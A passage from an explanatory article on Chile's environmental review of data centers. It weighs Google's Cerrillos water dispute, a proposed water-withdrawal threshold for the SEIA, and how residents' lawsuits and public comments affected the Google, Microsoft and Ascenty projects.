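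At Cerrillos, the dispute over whether Google's first assessment had been good enough lasted almost four years, much longer than the assessment itself. Google got its first approval about seven months after the SEA accepted the declaration. The 2026 inquiry, which is supposed to be the quick route, took around four months. A better study of the aquifer in 2019, with a comment period, might have taken less time overall. However, Ascenty's Quilicura project spent at least ten months in assessment, so Cerrillos may not be typical.

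A water threshold would address the strongest argument on each side. If any data center planning to withdraw more than, say, a few liters per second had to enter the SEIA, water use would not hold up air-cooled projects, but a second center like Google's in Quilicura would have to go through the review. The government would need a separate rule for noise and heat near homes.

### What residents changed

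In Cerrillos, opponents got what they wanted on water. Google returned to the site with a design that had no cooling towers. The change began while the lawsuit was pending, two years before the ruling. Google has since adopted air cooling for other places with scarce water, so it might have changed the design anyway. But the pause in the case, the inquiry filed soon afterwards and the municipality's withdrawal make it very likely that the lawsuit at least made the change happen sooner.

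The wells would have supplied about 2.8 billion liters a year, based on the rough estimate of 88 liters per second. They would have taken a little over two minutes to supply the 12,500 liters that Tombras says Quili.AI saved.

Public comment has had smaller and less certain effects. Vallejos Calderón has filed observations on Microsoft's Quilicura project since 2022. Microsoft later replaced the project with sites that it says use no water for cooling, but nobody has shown that his comments caused the change. In Ascenty's case, the municipality used the assessment to make a modest request for help with the San Ignacio canal, which the company had to answer.

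These methods take much more effort than spending a Saturday at a laptop for Quili.AI. Fuentes stayed in the Cerrillos case for more than three years, even after the municipality and her neighbors had left it and her own lawyer had tried to leave. She could win because the court had an approval to annul. The SEA's decision of October 2026 leaves her former neighbors with no approval to challenge. Because that decision was an answer to an inquiry, it is unclear whether any court would hear a case against it.
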